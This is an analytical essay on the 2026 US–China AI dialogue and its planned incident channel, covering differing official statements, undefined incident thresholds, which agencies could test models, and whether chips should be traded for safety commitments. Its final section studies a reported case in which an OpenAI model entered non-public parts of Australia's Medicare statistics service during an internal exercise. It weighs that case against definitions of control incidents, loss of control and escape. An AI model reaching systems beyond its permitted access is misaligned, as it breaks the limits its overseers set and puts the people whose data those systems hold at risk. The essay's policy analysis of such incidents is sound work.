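Xi visited Washington later that week, and by 26 September both governments had published statements. Stan (2026) quotes the White House statement in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese statement is in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

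| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which both leaders had supposedly agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

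The two versions are so alike that officials probably worked from a common text, yet the governments used different names for the technology itself. The term "super intelligence" could cause practical problems, because anyone who took it in its usual sense could conclude that no "SI incident" had ever happened.

The missing definition of a qualifying incident is more serious. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stan reports that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, but neither published version includes that threshold.

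The channel only partly resembles the Cold War "red telephone" to which some people have compared it. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 carried messages between leaders, who could decide when a crisis was bad enough to use it. An AI channel would probably depend on officials who receive reports of odd software behaviour and have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to pass them on. In *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, EconoTimes (2026) summarises an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for this decision and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

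A closer precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. Officials on both sides knew what a detonation was. Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a line, but they have not yet agreed on what event would prompt its use.

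China and the US also plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI agent got into a military network, officials would need to know which of the two channels to use.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. That limit would allow an exchange of warnings but not a joint body that decided which models were safe to release.

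### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent gave his fullest account of what he wanted from the next round. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on the speech, quotes him as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". CAISI and China's testing institutes do this work. However, according to EconoTimes, China's public summary of the dialogue did not list pre-release testing.

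Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Even so, the leaders seem to have agreed that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said so afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But in the same interview, Bessent described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering "major" operations. The narrower version might not cover a drone unit's smaller operations.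 BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety but gives no terms, so it is weak evidence that one exists.

It is unclear whether the round of the AI dialogue due in November took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date. Coverage of the Shenzhen summit describes the leaders' conversation but no separate session on AI. On 24 November Caixin published an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri with a caption that still listed the next round as due that month. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the US government may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange it had promised.

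There is also no public list of participants, so there is no evidence that CAISSI, CAICT or any other institute took part. Technical staff may still have attended, since governments rarely name every adviser at such talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who leads and who can test

Asia Society describes the expertise-authority gap in terms of five functions a government needs for these talks: testing models, judging threats to national security, weighing the effects on industry, conducting diplomacy and getting a decision from top leaders. No agency in either country performs all five.

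In the United States, Bessent has the president's trust and knows his Chinese counterpart well. But the Treasury is new to AI, and Asia Society expects the many other agencies involved to stretch his small staff. CAISI can test models but cannot stop a release. The NSA has technical skill and much more influence in Washington than CAISI, but it is an intelligence agency that also attacks foreign networks, which would make it an awkward choice for a first meeting with China. The Office of the National Cyber Director wants to lead American policy on advanced models, although its experience is mostly in defending networks.

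China also divides negotiating authority and technical expertise among different bodies. He Lifeng oversees finance and trade negotiations. The Foreign Ministry handles international talks on AI, but it has neither the rank nor the technical staff to direct the ministries that manage the industry. It relies on outside experts, including Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua. CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and some other members of CnAISDA have the skills to test models, but none of them can negotiate for the government. The Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market, but it does not specialise in the dangers of the most advanced models.

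Some of the people who matter most in China may never meet an American negotiator. Asia Society points to Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who has a senior role in the Party commission that oversees the Cyberspace Administration. A warning from that regulator could reach Xi quickly through Cai, but a CAICT report given to an American delegation in New York might not.

CAISI has no single counterpart within CnAISDA. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few of CnAISDA's members and give them more power. It also suggests watching for Zeng Yi in the Chinese delegation. He has the technical knowledge and has worked with the UN, so his presence would be a sign that Beijing wanted a technical discussion. A named role for CAISI would be a comparable sign on the American side. Asia Society found that, as of June, American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged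 seriously with China's AI safety specialists.

Asia Society argues that this lack of capacity may be a more immediate obstacle than mistrust. Events since June only partly support that. Two officials with authority but little technical knowledge agreed on an incident channel in one meeting, which suggests that political will can produce a channel without institutes. Nobody has since explained the channel's purpose in enough detail for anyone to use it, and testers could help with that. But Trump's reluctance to accept guardrails is unrelated to the shortage of testers.

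Leaving AI with the trade negotiators also means that the AI dialogue could stop if the trade truce collapsed, even if the technical work was going well. In September, the negotiators extended the truce by only two months. The advantage is that He and Bessent already meet regularly, while officials at their level would have to make time for a separate AI channel.

### What should the two sides discuss?

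American and Chinese specialists propose rather similar agendas. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic. According to Concordia AI's summary, in the week of the Beijing summit she proposed exchanges on how to evaluate safety, joint or parallel exercises based on hypothetical incidents, talks on terminology, and ways to communicate about real incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings would also start small, with limited exchanges of technical information that does not reveal sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. He warns that distrust could hinder even those.

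Xiao's centre and Brookings already run the unofficial dialogue that produced the glossary of AI terms. Officials who wanted to define an incident could start from that glossary, which would bring the experts' work into the official talks with little extra work.

Xiao called for communication about incidents in May, and the governments agreed on a channel in September. This order of events is consistent with expert influence. But the Americans proposed an alert system themselves, and hotlines are well known in arms control, so Bessent could have thought of one without a Tsinghua scholar's suggestion.

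Before the November round, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a more demanding agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said the September talks had been short of time and the two countries planned to move on to specific problems. They could agree on which risks are major and which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one.

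Those are the right questions, and a state-linked outlet raised them in public, which is notable. The penalty for failing to report, raised in the last question, would meet resistance in Washington because it looks much more like the global governance that Kratsios rejects. It would also be hard to enforce, since the government that hides an incident may be the only one that knows about it.

Abiri suggests that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to Bessent's wish to compare pre-release tests, but it would also make tests mandatory. Bessent could exchange testing methods immediately, but a shared requirement would need a change in American policy because federal testing is voluntary.

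Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes safety "in parallel", which avoids much of this difficulty. The two governments could each take their own measures without choosing formal counterparts, and could continue if the trade talks broke down. But neither side could easily tell whether the other's measures worked. Parallel action would still need some exchange of test methods, so Sheehan's proposal and Xiao's complement each other.

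Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets three conditions for cooperation, according to Concordia AI. It should be reciprocal, limited to high-risk problems such as cyber attacks and loss of control, and open to developing countries. On reciprocity, she writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments defined by the United States alone.

Her objection is reasonable, and Americans would say the same about a Chinese safety test that marked a model down for criticising the Communist Party. But who runs a test and who can check it matter more than who wrote it. Z.ai ran ExploitBench, a test written by an American university, on its own model, and Shanghai AI Lab uses British software. Chinese testers seem willing to use foreign tools when they can inspect them and produce the results themselves. A public test that both countries ran would probably meet Cai's condition,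 but a private CAISI test whose questions nobody in China may see would not.

Her third condition is harder to reconcile with American policy. Incident reports exchanged by two governments are useful partly because few people see them. If the dialogue opened to many countries, the US government would probably see this as the start of the global body it has ruled out.

The specialists also disagree about which danger to take up first. Asia Society thinks that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest, because neither government wants terrorists to learn from an AI model how to make such weapons. It considers cyber attacks more sensitive because the US has accused China of breaking into critical infrastructure. This order makes political sense, but the reverse may be easier for testing, since several countries have already run the same public cyber test, while tests of weapons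 knowledge depend on secrets that neither side would share. Negotiators could agree on a statement about biological weapons while testers begin with published software flaws.

### Why chips are a poor price for safety

Because trade officials lead the talks, they could be tempted to make a deal in which the United States relaxes its controls on advanced chips and China accepts safety measures in return. China's TC260 has given them an opening for such a deal by counting foreign export restrictions among the risks to AI safety.

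Exchanging chips for safety commitments would be lopsided, because a company can use the chips for years and the seller cannot take them back, while a promise to test models or report incidents is easy to break and difficult to verify. The computing power would also help Chinese developers build more capable models before anyone had agreed on how to test them. And if a government learned that it could get concessions in return for safety measures, it would have a reason to withhold measures it needed for its own protection.

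Recent events weaken the best argument for a trade, which is that Beijing may refuse to make major concessions without one. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips, including on renting computing power in overseas data centres, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, yet the leaders still discussed AI. Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they could legally buy, as they try to build a supply of their own. If he is right, permission to buy more of them would not be worth much to Beijing.

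Chip controls can still harm the talks even if the two subjects are kept apart. Cai warns against using AI security as a general justification for restricting cloud services, open-source models and scientific exchange. A Chinese negotiator could point to the new rule on rented computing power as an example of this. American officials would have an easier time if they defended chip controls as competition or military policy and kept the word "safety" for dangers that both countries share.

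### Would an incident in Australia count?

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's models entered parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were not open to the public. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and the company found no evidence that individual records had been accessed. The US and China agreed on their channel three months later, so nobody had a duty to use it, but the case is a good test of what the two governments would have to decide.

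The answer depends on whose definition they use:

| Test | Would the Australian case count? |
|---|---|
| A threat to national security, as the United States proposed | Probably not, if the model reached only health statistics |
| A "control incident", as NIST, the NSA and CISA define it | Yes, if nobody told the model to do it, it compromised OpenAI's rules or safeguards, and the action was significant |
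| Loss of control in the Tsinghua glossary | Yes, if the model departed from its intended objectives |
| Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report | No, unless regaining control was extremely costly or impossible |
| A serious loss of control or an escape, in Yuyuan Tantian's terms | Unclear: someone would have to decide whether reaching an outside system is an escape |

Bessent has described the channel as a way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. Under that description, Washington would report an incident involving an OpenAI model, because OpenAI is an American company. The rule is less clear for open-weight models. If a user in Brazil ran a Chinese model that broke into an American hospital's computers, Beijing might fairly reply that it knew nothing about the incident. The governments would need to decide whether a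 model belongs to its developer's country or the country of the person running it.

The US government could tell China about an incident at OpenAI only if the company had first told a federal agency, and OpenAI's agreement with CAISI is voluntary. California requires developers to report some serious incidents, but its law does not require anyone to tell Beijing. Without a federal duty to report, the US side of the channel depends on companies' willingness to share information. Bessent's view that AI companies must answer for what their agents do would support such a duty.

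Someone would then have to assess the report. In the United States, CAISI could assess the model's behaviour and CISA the breach. In China, the national computer emergency response centre would be a natural recipient because it led the drafting of the second safety framework. It could ask Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT for a technical opinion. These bodies would be better at this work than the Treasury or He Lifeng's office, which would need to hear only about the worst cases.

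A first alert would not need much evidence. It could give the time, the kind of system affected, whether the model was acting on instructions, whether the developer had stopped it, and whether copies were still running elsewhere. It should leave out the method, which could help an attacker. China might later want proof. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to personal records, but this is weaker than a finding that no access took place, and its strength depends on how complete the logs are. The Australian service should have its own records, so Australian officials could check the company's account without giving Beijing the model or the full logs.

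Australia also has a better claim than China to the first warning, because the system was Australian, but a channel between Washington and Beijing does not help Australia. The same problem would arise if China sent a notice about an incident in Kenya or Brazil. This problem is the strongest practical argument for including other countries, as Cai wants.

Whether Beijing should hear about such a case depends on what the channel is for. If it is meant to prevent a crisis, the threshold for reporting should be high. The danger is that Chinese engineers find an American company's AI inside a Chinese network and take it for an attack by the US government, a kind of mistake that Xiao has warned about. A model in an Australian statistics service creates no such danger, and officials who received many minor alerts would learn to ignore the channel.

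If the purpose is to learn how these failures happen, the threshold should be much lower. Yuyuan Tantian argues that nobody will understand how the risk develops without a collection of cases, which requires reports. The Australian incident would be a valuable case because it involved a real system and apparently did little harm. It would fit better in a regular exchange between technical institutes than in an emergency message.

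Governments would still hesitate to report incidents. An American report would give China evidence that American companies cannot control their models, and a Chinese report could be used in the next American assessment of Chinese AI. The two sides could reduce this problem by promising not to publish each other's reports or use them to rank companies. They could also begin with incidents that are already public, such as this one, where a government would lose little by sharing what it knew.
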